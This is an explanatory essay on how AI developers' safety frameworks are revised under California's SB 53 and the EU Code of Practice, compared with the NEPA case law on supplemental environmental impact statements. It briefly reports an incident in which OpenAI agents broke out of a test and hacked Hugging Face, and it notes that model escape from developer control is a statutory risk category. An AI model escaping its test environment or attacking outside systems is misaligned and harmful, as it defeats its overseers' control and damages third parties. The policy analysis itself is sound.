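# When AI developers must revise their safety frameworks, and how weakening changes are detected

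## Safety frameworks and the laws that refer to them

A safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out how it will judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and what it will do if so. Companies usually consider models that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that could carry out or assist serious cyberattacks. Many frameworks also cover models that can do AI research as well as a human expert, since they could speed up AI development. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks were voluntary for about two years. California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to them, so rewriting a framework, or leaving it unchanged for too long, can now have legal consequences.

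### One commitment, taken apart

Most frameworks rest on conditional commitments: if a model can do X, the developer will put safeguard Y in place. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a fairly clear specimen, quoted at length in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it put forward the idea of such policies in 2023.)

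The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, is reached when a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. "Counterfactual" assistance is help beyond what the person could have had anyway, which OpenAI measures against unlimited access to the tools that existed in 2021.

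The developer then runs evaluations to find out whether a given model has crossed the threshold. A careless test can understate what a model can do, so some frameworks also commit the developer to "elicitation", a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, checked how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. These tests provide only indirect evidence about a threshold like OpenAI's, so the developer's staff must judge whether the results amount to meaningful assistance.

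OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm, and it must have appropriate security controls in place while the model is still in development. If a model reaches Critical, the next level up, OpenAI must also have the safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Two less conspicuous parts of a framework are governance, meaning who decides, and the update clause. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm and are the basis for the thresholds. The update clause sets out how and when the developer will revise the framework. Under this clause, the developer can change everything described so far, including who counts as a novice, the 2021 baseline, what "sufficiently" requires,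 and the order in which safeguards and release must come.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Ideally, a framework sets one threshold for a model's danger and another for how well its safeguards work, and the developer pauses if the model reaches the first and the safeguards cannot reach the second. The median framework scored 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34%. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, and the scores measure what the documents contain, which may differ from what the companies do. But a hypothetical framework that combined the best practices among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't only reflect the immaturity of the science. A good part of the shortfall comes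 from phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which developers use to reserve discretion, often over the most consequential steps, such as pausing development.

### From voluntary paper to legal duty

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. METR first compared the policies in August 2024, when there were three. By December 2025 there were twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

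The twelve frameworks differ more than their shared label suggests. All of them describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy, but only nine contain capability thresholds. Eight contain conditions for halting development, and seven address elicitation. Cohere's framework deals with matters such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which are very different from risks such as engineered pandemics.

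The EU was the first to give safety frameworks legal force. The EU AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), and a signatory must give the EU AI Office, the regulator, a framework that meets set criteria. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs answers to the regulator partly through its framework.

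The EU Code also sets some requirements for what frameworks must contain. Under Measure 4.1, which METR reproduces, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The last condition is useful because a framework has no thresholds left to trigger once the developer's current models have passed them all.

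California followed with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its central requirement, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines that risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

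The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds, the safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models from theft and the risks of using models inside the company. The sixth topic is how the developer updates the framework itself, including any criteria that trigger an update. In the act's opening findings, the Legislature explained that it made all this compulsory because the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

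A developer must publish a safety framework if it meets two conditions. First, it must have trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", meaning a broadly capable model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Second, the developer and its affiliates must have had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A developer that meets only the first condition must publish a shorter report on each new model, but does not have to publish a framework.

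The computing test already looks unreliable. In October 2025 Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warned that more efficient methods could produce dangerous models below the threshold, though they also expected the other major laboratories to cross it soon. Later evidence has supported the warning more than the expectation. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower since June 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). One model above the threshold is enough to bring a company of Anthropic's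 size under the act, but the framework the act requires has to cover only the company's "frontier models". A developer could therefore leave models below the threshold out of its framework, however capable they are, without breaching this duty. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the act's definitions, though only the Legislature can change them.

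As Singer and Phillips-Robins explain, SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety standards and methods, and then requires the company to follow what it has written. The law does not define an acceptable level of safety. This was deliberate. After vetoing a heavier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach that builds on the industry's expertise and sets up independent ways to check its claims. There is a decent case for this approach, because the companies know most about their own models, and a regulator that wrote detailed technical rules in 2025 would probably have been rewriting them within months. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the frontier AI laws that California,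 New York and Illinois have all enacted, uses similar reasoning.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits for some systems, but legislators removed that provision before final passage, which left the law with less verification and more reliance on trust in developers. If the law holds a developer to its own text, the developer also has an incentive to write vaguely, because a precise, strict framework carries more legal risk than one with phrases like "as appropriate," which are hard to violate. California's government seems to have become less comfortable with this arrangement. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for the state, rather than companies, to set baseline standards for everyone. These are still proposals, and for now developers write their own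 standards.

### Stale frameworks and loosened ones

A developer may also rewrite its framework. It should be able to, because the tests are immature, the threat models are partly guesswork, and developers need to act on what they learn. But a standard that a developer writes for itself and can freely revise can fail in two different ways.

A safety framework can become outdated even if its text stays the same, because the facts that justified it can change. Suppose a developer adopted OpenAI's biology threshold, tested its models with written questions, and found them well below it. A year later, the same company has models that work for days as agents and can operate laboratory software. The company may still be complying with every sentence of the unchanged framework, but the written questions no longer reveal much about what the models can do for a novice. Stelling and colleagues point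 out that even if a model's own capabilities stay constant, new attack methods or better software built around it can make safeguards inadequate.

Events can have the same effect. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, in California's view, the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident to the state. Under SB 53, whether such an event should lead a developer to revisit its framework depends largely on criteria the developer itself writes.

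A framework can also be loosened through changes in wording that readers fail to notice. A new version of the same commitment might require safeguards "within a reasonable time of" deployment instead of before it, or say only that the developer "aims to" have them. Only a few words would change in a document of perhaps thirty pages, which the company would announce as an improvement and which may well improve other things. Frameworks go through many versions. Anthropic's had reached 2.2 by METR's comparison of December 2025, and the company has revised it since. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that appeared to have weakened from one version to the next without clear justification. They add that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a weakening from a legitimate adaptation.

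The two failures, staleness and loosening, call for different remedies, and the remedies interfere with each other. To prevent staleness, a rule should force the developer to revisit the framework when the facts change. But every revision is also a chance to loosen the framework, and a single new version can update an obsolete test while softening a commitment elsewhere. A regulator that worried only about loosening might make revision so difficult that developers preferred to let their frameworks go out of date. Comparing versions is the obvious way to catch loosening, but it doesn't help against staleness, because a stale framework has no new version to compare.

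Courts have hardly begun to deal with AI frameworks, but they have long experience with official analyses that have gone out of date. The closest case law comes from US environmental law. A federal agency must publish an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that significantly affects the environment, such as building a dam or opening land to drilling. The project may then run for decades, during which the plans change or scientists learn something new, and opponents go to court to argue that the agency must revisit its analysis. Like an AI developer, the agency wrote the analysis of its own project, would usually prefer to get on with the work, and is the first to decide whether the new facts are important enough to require another look.

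## Duties to review, revise and publish

Federal agencies can consult decades of court decisions on when to reopen an old analysis, while AI developers have only a few sentences of California statute, about a page of the EU Code, and whatever rules they have written for themselves. These sources contain four separate duties, and a company can satisfy one while neglecting another.

A duty to review requires the developer to check whether its framework is still adequate. A duty to revise requires it to change the framework once a stated condition holds. A duty to publish requires it to tell the public or a regulator what it changed, usually with reasons. A duty to comply requires it to follow the version in force at the time. Suppose a company reviews its framework every January, notices that its biology tests are obsolete, and leaves them in place. It has reviewed the framework without revising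 it, and it can still comply with the old text because obsolete tests are usually easy to run and pass.

### California's yearly review

Most of SB 53's rules on frameworks are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. Under subdivision (b)(1), as AGORA reproduces it, a large developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. The review is compulsory, but an update is required only when appropriate, and the act does not specify who decides that.

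In practice the developer will decide whether an update is appropriate. On a stricter reading, "as appropriate" sets an objective standard, so a developer whose own review showed the framework to be inadequate would break the law by not updating it. This reading has some support, because otherwise the word "update" adds very little. But it would be hard to enforce, since subdivision (b)(1) does not require the developer to write the review down, publish it or send it to anyone. Elsewhere in the same section, the Legislature requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from using models internally, normally every three months. The yearly review, which a company could apparently complete in a single afternoon, has no similar reporting requirement.

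Subdivision (a)(6) comes closest to a duty to revise. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "revisiting and updating" it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". A developer must describe whatever criteria it has, but the word "any" seemingly allows a developer without criteria to describe a process consisting of the yearly meeting. Criteria included in the framework are legally binding, because the developer must comply with what it has written. For example, a company whose framework commits it to revising its threat models within 60 days of a serious incident must do so. It could also delete that commitment, but would then presumably have to publish the new text and justify the deletion.

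No outside event forces a revision in California unless the developer has written that event into its framework. After a critical safety incident, the developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It does not have to revisit the framework that failed to prevent the incident. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a report summarising the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, but it does not have to revise the framework, even if the new model has made the framework's tests useless. A new attack on safeguards, or a scientific finding that undercuts a threat model, has no legal consequence before the next yearly review and may have none then.

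Under subdivision (b)(2), a developer that makes a "material modification" has 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. The act does not define the term. The 30 days start when the modification is made, so the public may learn of a change weeks after it takes effect. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

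### The EU Code's event trigger

The EU Code is more demanding on almost every point, at least for companies that sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider may also show compliance with the EU AI Act by other means. The European Commission could not begin enforcing these rules until 2 August 2026. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as American signatories, but not Meta, and notes that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

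Under Measure 1.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must assess its framework every twelve months, counting from when it put its model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined", or will undermine, the adequacy of the framework or the company's adherence to it. Examples of such grounds are an upcoming change in how the company develops models that could make the risks unacceptable, new abilities in a model, safeguards that have become less effective, and a serious incident or near miss involving the company's own models "or similar models".

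The phrase "similar models" extends the trigger to other companies' accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, any other signatory with comparable agents had to consider whether the episode cast doubt on its own framework. It would not have had to do an assessment if it could reasonably conclude that the risks from its own models were still acceptable. California's act would not have required it to consider the question.

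In the assessment, the company must judge whether the framework suits its models as it develops and sells them now and as it expects to over the next twelve months. It must also record any times it failed to follow the framework and why, and draw up a remediation plan if there is a risk of further failures.

Under the Code, signatories update the framework "as appropriate", the same wording California uses. Unlike California, the Code states the aim of these updates, which is to keep the framework's required contents up to date and the whole "at least state-of-the-art". Anyone with the document can check whether some of those contents are out of date. For instance, a framework must include the company's estimate of when a model will exceed the highest risk tier that its models have reached so far. If that model arrives a year early, the estimate is wrong and the company has to replace it.

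Measure 4.1 is stronger still, and it requires a tier that the model has not yet reached. For the risks that the Code names, a company has no alternative to this requirement. Once a model reaches the top tier, the framework no longer meets the Code, and the company has to add a tier. This is probably the clearest duty to revise in either text, because it depends on a fact about the model and applies whether or not the developer volunteered it.

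| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, review | The calendar | At least once a year | None named | A review, and an update "as appropriate" |
| California, publication | A "material modification" | 30 days | The public | The modified framework and a justification |
| EU Code, assessment | The calendar, or reasonable grounds to think that adequacy or adherence is materially undermined | Twelve months, or sooner if such grounds arise | None named in Measure 1.3 | The framework's adequacy over the next twelve months, and the company's adherence so far |
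| EU Code, update | "As appropriate", including after an assessment | Without undue delay after an assessment | None named in Measure 1.3 | A changelog of how and why the framework changed, a version number and a date |
| EU Code, notice | The company confirms the updated framework | Five business days | The EU AI Office | The full framework, without redactions |

In California, the public gets the revised framework, possibly redacted, and a justification within a month. In the EU, the AI Office gets the complete text and the changelog within about a week, but Measures 1.3 and 1.4 do not require the company to publish either.

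### New York and Illinois

Two more states have enacted laws that follow California's pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois had approved SB 315 by the middle of 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes through June 2026, identifies four recurring measures, one of which is to implement a safety framework and update it regularly. This measure calls for updates on a schedule but, like California's law, doesn't specify what must happen before a developer has to change anything.

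CSIS finds that the state laws differ more in other provisions, some of which bear indirectly on whether frameworks go stale. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives 15 days. Illinois requires third-party evaluation, which legislators in New York and California removed from their bills before final passage. An outside evaluator who works through a company's tests has a good chance of noticing that they no longer measure much, which is useful but falls short of a duty to revise.

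### Triggers that developers write for themselves

California lets developers decide what triggers an update to their frameworks, so when they must update depends largely on their own update clauses. The triggers fall roughly into four groups: scheduled dates, changes in what models can do, incidents, and the developer's discretion.

Microsoft's framework requires reviews at regular intervals. The first version, published in February 2025, committed the company to "an explicit discussion" every six months about how to improve the document. The February 2026 version requires the discussion at least every twelve months. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of all the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, presents both texts alongside the explanation in Microsoft's changelog: "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

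Neither California nor the EU required this change. Both treat twelve months as the longest acceptable gap between reviews, so a company that reviewed its framework every six months would have satisfied both. Microsoft aligned with the law by dropping to the legal minimum. The practical loss may be slight, since the old commitment was only to a discussion. As a signatory of the EU Code, Microsoft must also reassess its framework when events undermine it. But legislators who set a legal minimum should expect some companies that already do more to drop to it.

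Outsiders also cannot easily check whether developers review their frameworks on schedule. Zhu found only one version each of Amazon's and NVIDIA's frameworks, both from February 2025. The companies may have reviewed these documents carefully and found nothing to change, or they may not have reviewed them at all. The public record looks the same either way, and under SB 53 this could continue for years.

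Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included a review trigger based on capabilities. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), version 2.1 of March 2025 added a commitment to re-evaluate the capability thresholds whenever the company moved up to a new set of required safeguards. This timing is sensible because a company most needs to know whether its next threshold is set correctly when it has just passed the previous one.

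A trigger like this differs from a trigger for testing a model again. Version 2.2 of the same policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" (a measure of training scale that also counts gains in efficiency), or after six months of accumulated improvements. Naver, the South Korean internet company, aimed in its 2024 framework to evaluate its systems every quarter, or earlier if their performance had increased sixfold. Both rules made the developer repeat its tests but did not make it check whether the tests were still adequate, which is what matters for staleness.

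Triggers that a company writes for itself can also be unclear, sometimes even to the company. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of model autonomy without revising its policy, although one ambiguous passage could be read as requiring a revision. The company thought the new test was better, and it removed the ambiguity from the next version of the policy. At the time, whether to revise was a matter of good practice. If the same passage were in a statutory framework today, it would be a matter of compliance with California law. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to draft its triggers very precisely or leave them out.

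The EU Code is the natural source for incident-based triggers. METR (2025) has drafted a template framework that draws on both the Code and SB 53. Its closing section on updates covers assessment triggers, the contents of an assessment and a changelog, all elements of the Code's Measure 1.3. A company that uses a template like this to write one document for both jurisdictions will have the EU's triggers in its California framework, and SB 53 requires it to comply with that framework. On that reading, California's attorney general could enforce a duty to revise that the state's Legislature never imposed.

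Developers make all other revisions at their own discretion, and these are most of the revisions that occur. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that versions 1.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to update it regularly. Anthropic has revised the policy more often than a yearly schedule would require, publishing version 3.0 in February 2026 and four more versions by early July. It issued version 3.1 partly because readers of 3.0 pointed out that the threshold for automated AI research was ambiguous. "Doubling the rate of progress" could have referred to AI capabilities in aggregate or to the productivity of researchers, and the company settled on the first meaning within six weeks. Discretion worked well here, and a rule that made revision slow or burdensome would have hindered the correction. However, nothing obliged Anthropic to respond, and a company that preferred the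 ambiguity could have kept it.

### Which document the law binds

All of these duties apply to a particular document, which may not be the one a company is known for. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Two Anthropic documents fit this definition. In December 2025, shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and announced that this would be its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary at the start, and the company's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) repeated the distinction in July.

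OpenAI has also published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which Zhu dates to 28 May 2026 and lists as a companion to the Preparedness Framework, whose current version dates from April 2025. Zhu's collection contains no companion document for xAI, which issued a new version of its only framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect.

On the face of it, then, a company can rewrite its voluntary policy without making a "material modification" to its statutory framework, so California law would not require it to publish or justify the change. Zhu reproduces the changelog of Anthropic's compliance framework, which lets readers compare when the two documents changed. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 and revised the risk tiers in the compliance framework on 2 March. It changed the policy's threshold for novel chemical and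 biological weapons on 26 May and the compliance framework's on 8 June. It clarified the policy's threshold for automated AI research on 2 April, but didn't revise the matching threshold in the compliance framework until June. It updated the policy again on 8 July and made the corresponding update to the compliance framework on 24 July.

Anthropic has tended to update its voluntary policy first and its statutory framework between six days and two months later. In the meantime, it is legally required to comply with the older text, while most people who look up its policy will find the newer one. Anthropic can drop a commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy without triggering any statutory step.

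Commitments can also move from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework. Version 2.2 of the voluntary policy described in some detail how Anthropic expected to audit its security, including periodic tests by independent experts. Zhu traces these commitments to a shorter passage in the compliance framework that describes regular testing and independent review. This passage is less detailed, but California can enforce it.

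When Anthropic introduced the compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". This fairly describes the commitments in that framework, but changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy are covered only by Anthropic's own promise to log each one on its website and in the document.

California might not accept such a clean division. Because the act defines a framework by its function, the attorney general could argue that a company's voluntary policy is part of its framework whatever the company calls it, especially if staff follow it when they decide whether to release a model. Section 22757.12 does not settle whether a developer with two such documents may choose between them. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made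 in good faith. So Anthropic would risk violating the act if its voluntary policy described safeguards it does not have, even if it remains free to remove them from the policy.

There is a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally required framework. A company that could be penalised for missing any goal in its only framework would have a strong reason to remove the ambitious ones. A voluntary policy lets it aim higher than the law requires and change its mind openly when it was wrong. The drawback is that anyone who wants to know what a company must do has to find the right document and compare it with the one the company talks about.

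### Models below the threshold

Even the statutory document has to cover only models above the 10^26 threshold, and most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below it. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to a clarification that the figure Kaplan disclosed includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The act also counts this training, so a difference in accounting alone does not explain why the models fall below the threshold.

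Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN's post, observed that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, California's revision duties apply in full to the framework for those models. For a Claude model below that threshold, Anthropic could let the model's tests go out of date without having to consider them in a yearly review. It could also drop a safeguard without publishing a justification, because the act never required the framework to include it. The act encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models.

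The EU Code fills part of this gap. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower than California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU rules but not California's. Under Measure 1.1, signatories must also consider the models they are developing or using, as well as those on the market. Anthropic uses its compliance framework for other regulations besides SB 53, presumably including the EU's, so the document may well cover many Claude models that California's definition leaves out, largely because of European law.

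Outsiders cannot easily tell which models are covered. IT之家 notes that AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and Anthropic has not given figures for individual models. Nesov had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold, but concluded after the disclosure that several of them were probably below it. A model that starts below the threshold can also cross it after release through further training. The framework must then apply to that model, but only the developer will know that it has crossed the threshold.

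IT之家 also reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. The threshold can only be part of the explanation, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the act's other grounds are similarly narrow. A lower threshold would probably not have made the break-in reportable, and certainly would not have required anyone to revise a framework.

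*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the act's definitions are due by 1 January 2027. In making its recommendations, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. Compute does well on the first criterion but badly on the second. Pretraining loss, which Kaplan discusses as a way for companies to pace development, would do badly on both. It measures how well a raw model compresses text, so a company cannot know it for certain until training is under way. It also does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models gain much of their skill in science and coding.

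The simplest change would be to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic favours 10^25 operations, and McCandlish accepts that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. In a statement published with the European Commission text, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed that figure within a few years, though they wrote the rules with about five to fifteen companies in mind. This would be less of a problem in California than in the EU, because California's revenue test would still exempt smaller companies, and a lower threshold would mostly bring in more models from companies that already have to publish a framework.

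## When environmental law requires a supplemental impact statement

An AI developer that must update its framework only "as appropriate" has little guidance on which new facts require an update. US courts have been deciding a similar question since the early 1970s, in lawsuits over dams, highways and timber sales.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before a major action. The statement must describe the likely effects, the harm the agency cannot avoid, and the alternatives. NEPA does not tell the agency which alternative to choose, and it allows the agency to approve a project that will do significant harm. *Acting with No Regret*, a 2014 review of the case law by Smith and Kanatas, describes an airport that the Federal Aviation Administration found would do significant harm to natural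 resources but approved because it saw no prudent alternative. NEPA's purpose is to make officials study the harm, and to let the public and other agencies object, before the agency commits itself.

The act does not specify whether an agency must update a statement it has already finished. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body that NEPA created, filled this gap with a regulation. For decades, the regulation required a supplement when the agency made "substantial changes" to its project that were relevant to the environment, or when there were "significant new circumstances or information" bearing on the project or its effects. For example, moving a planned highway into a wetland is a change to the project, while learning that an endangered bird nests along the original route is new information.

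A supplement takes a lot of work. Under the Army Corps of Engineers' rules in the 1980s, for example, the Corps had to circulate a draft for comment and then publish a final version, much as it had for the original statement. Agencies therefore have a reason to conclude that they don't need one.

### The Elk Creek Dam

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), which concerned a planned 238-foot concrete dam on Elk Creek in southwest Oregon. In 1962, after repeated floods, Congress authorised the Army Corps of Engineers to build this dam and two others in the Rogue River basin. The Corps had finished the other two by 1981.

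Much of the argument was about fish, because the Rogue is one of the country's best fishing rivers. In its 1971 impact statement for Elk Creek, the Corps admitted that it needed to know more about turbidity, or cloudiness, which makes it harder for fish to see food or a lure. A computer model predicted in 1974 that the dam would make the river slightly cloudier. Oregon's governor then asked the Corps to suspend the project until it could see how the Lost Creek Dam affected the river. In 1979 the Corps compared the model's predictions for Lost Creek with measurements and became more confident in the model. In December 1980 it published a supplement predicting that the cloudier water would have no major effect on fish production, though it might sometimes spoil the fishing.

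Congress funded construction in August 1985. Two months later, four Oregon groups, including fly-fishers and river guides, sued to stop it. They argued that the Corps had to prepare a second supplement because of two documents written since the first.

One was an internal memorandum from February 1985 by two biologists at the Oregon Department of Fish and Wildlife. Using a draft study of the Lost Creek Dam, they estimated that warming the river by one degree Celsius in January would cut the survival of young spring chinook salmon by 60 to 80 percent. They also reported that an estimated 76 percent of the fall chinook had died before spawning in 1979, and 32 percent in 1980, during outbreaks of disease, and they suspected that the dam had contributed. The other was a set of 1982 soil maps by the federal Soil Conservation Service. The soils near Elk Creek differed from those the Corps had assumed,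 and the groups took this to mean that the water would be cloudier than predicted.

The Corps answered in January 1986 with a "supplemental information report", a shorter document explaining why it did not need a full supplement. It accepted the biological reasoning about temperature but pointed out that nobody had validated the state's model, and that state scientists had since lowered their estimate of the loss to between 30 and 40 percent. The Corps also reported how much the Elk Creek Dam would warm the river, a figure the biologists had lacked. In most cases the dam would cool the water or make no difference, and the largest increase was 0.6 degrees. Operators could also adjust the temperature by releasing water from any of five levels.

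As for disease, salmon had died without spawning even before the Lost Creek Dam closed, and no similar outbreak had followed the closing of the Applegate Dam. The Corps also hired two outside experts, who criticized the state study's methods, though neither dismissed the whole study. The Corps did not discuss the soil maps and wrote only that it still expected the turbidity it had predicted in 1980.

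The trial judge sided with the Corps. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed because it thought the new information was probably accurate and the Corps' experts had not evaluated it carefully enough. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Corps on this question. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that there was "little doubt" the Corps would have needed a second supplement if everything in the two documents had been new and accurate. But the Corps had examined the evidence and reasonably concluded that nothing significant in them was both new and accurate.

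The Court was somewhat generous to the Corps. It treated the biologists' failure to alert the Corps before the lawsuit as a sign that their concerns were not very serious, although state employees may have other reasons for not sharing an internal memorandum. The Court, rather than the Corps, also reasoned that the soil maps were unimportant because the Corps' turbidity studies had also used samples of actual river water.

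### The test in steps

Stevens did not number the parts of the test, but an agency and a reviewing court can work through them in roughly this order:

1. Does a major federal action remain? Once an agency has finished its project, a new analysis can no longer influence what it does. The Elk Creek Dam was about one-third complete, so the Corps still had a decision to inform.
2. Is the information new, and does it bear on the environmental effects of the remaining work? The Court refused to require a supplement for every new fact, because an agency would then be forever waiting for updates that were themselves out of date by the time it decided.
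3. Does the information show that the remaining work will affect the environment significantly, in a way or to an extent that the agency has not already considered? A serious harm that the agency analysed properly the first time does not require a supplement.
4. Has the agency taken a "hard look" at the information and given reasons for its decision? It must do this even if it concludes that the information is unimportant.
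5. Was the agency's decision "arbitrary and capricious"? A court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and whether it made a clear error of judgment. This is the usual standard under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies in court.

An agency must therefore always review information that might be significant (the "hard look"), but it must revise its impact statement with a supplement only if the information turns out to be significant.

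The groups and the Corps disagreed most about who should decide what is significant. The groups argued that significance was essentially a legal question, which judges could answer for themselves. The Court instead saw a factual dispute about fish and water that called for technical expertise, and it held that an agency may rely on its own qualified experts even if a judge finds the other side's experts more persuasive. But judges must still read the record carefully, and they may not defer to an agency just because it wants the matter closed.

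### When agencies lose

Most appeals courts now ask whether new information gives a "seriously different picture" of a project's environmental effects. That test is hardly more precise than "significant". CEQ's regulations listed ten factors for judging how severe an effect is, including public health, scientific uncertainty and harm to endangered species, but Smith and Kanatas found that lower courts seldom considered them seriously. In practice, the courts look closely at what the agency did when it learned the new information.

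In *Friends of the Clearwater v. Dombeck* (2000), the Ninth Circuit found that the Forest Service had done too little. The agency had completed an impact statement in 1989 for four timber sales in Idaho's Nez Perce National Forest, most of them in old-growth forest. In 1998, with two of the sales still unfinished, environmental groups wrote to the agency to demand a supplement because the government had listed several fish as threatened or endangered since 1989. The Forest Service replied that it had already considered these changes and had modified the sales to protect the species.

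After suing, the groups found better arguments. The Forest Service had classified seven more species as "sensitive", meaning it was concerned about their survival. It had also acknowledged that the forest plan's standards for preserving old growth and dead standing trees were inadequate, and the 1989 impact statement relied on those standards. The agency argued that none of this mattered because enough old growth would remain after the sales to satisfy even the newer standards.

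The Ninth Circuit found this argument irrelevant because nothing in the record showed that the agency had considered the question before the groups sued, and NEPA required it to do so in good time. It did not matter that the groups' original letters had left out this information, because the agency was responsible for watching for new information.

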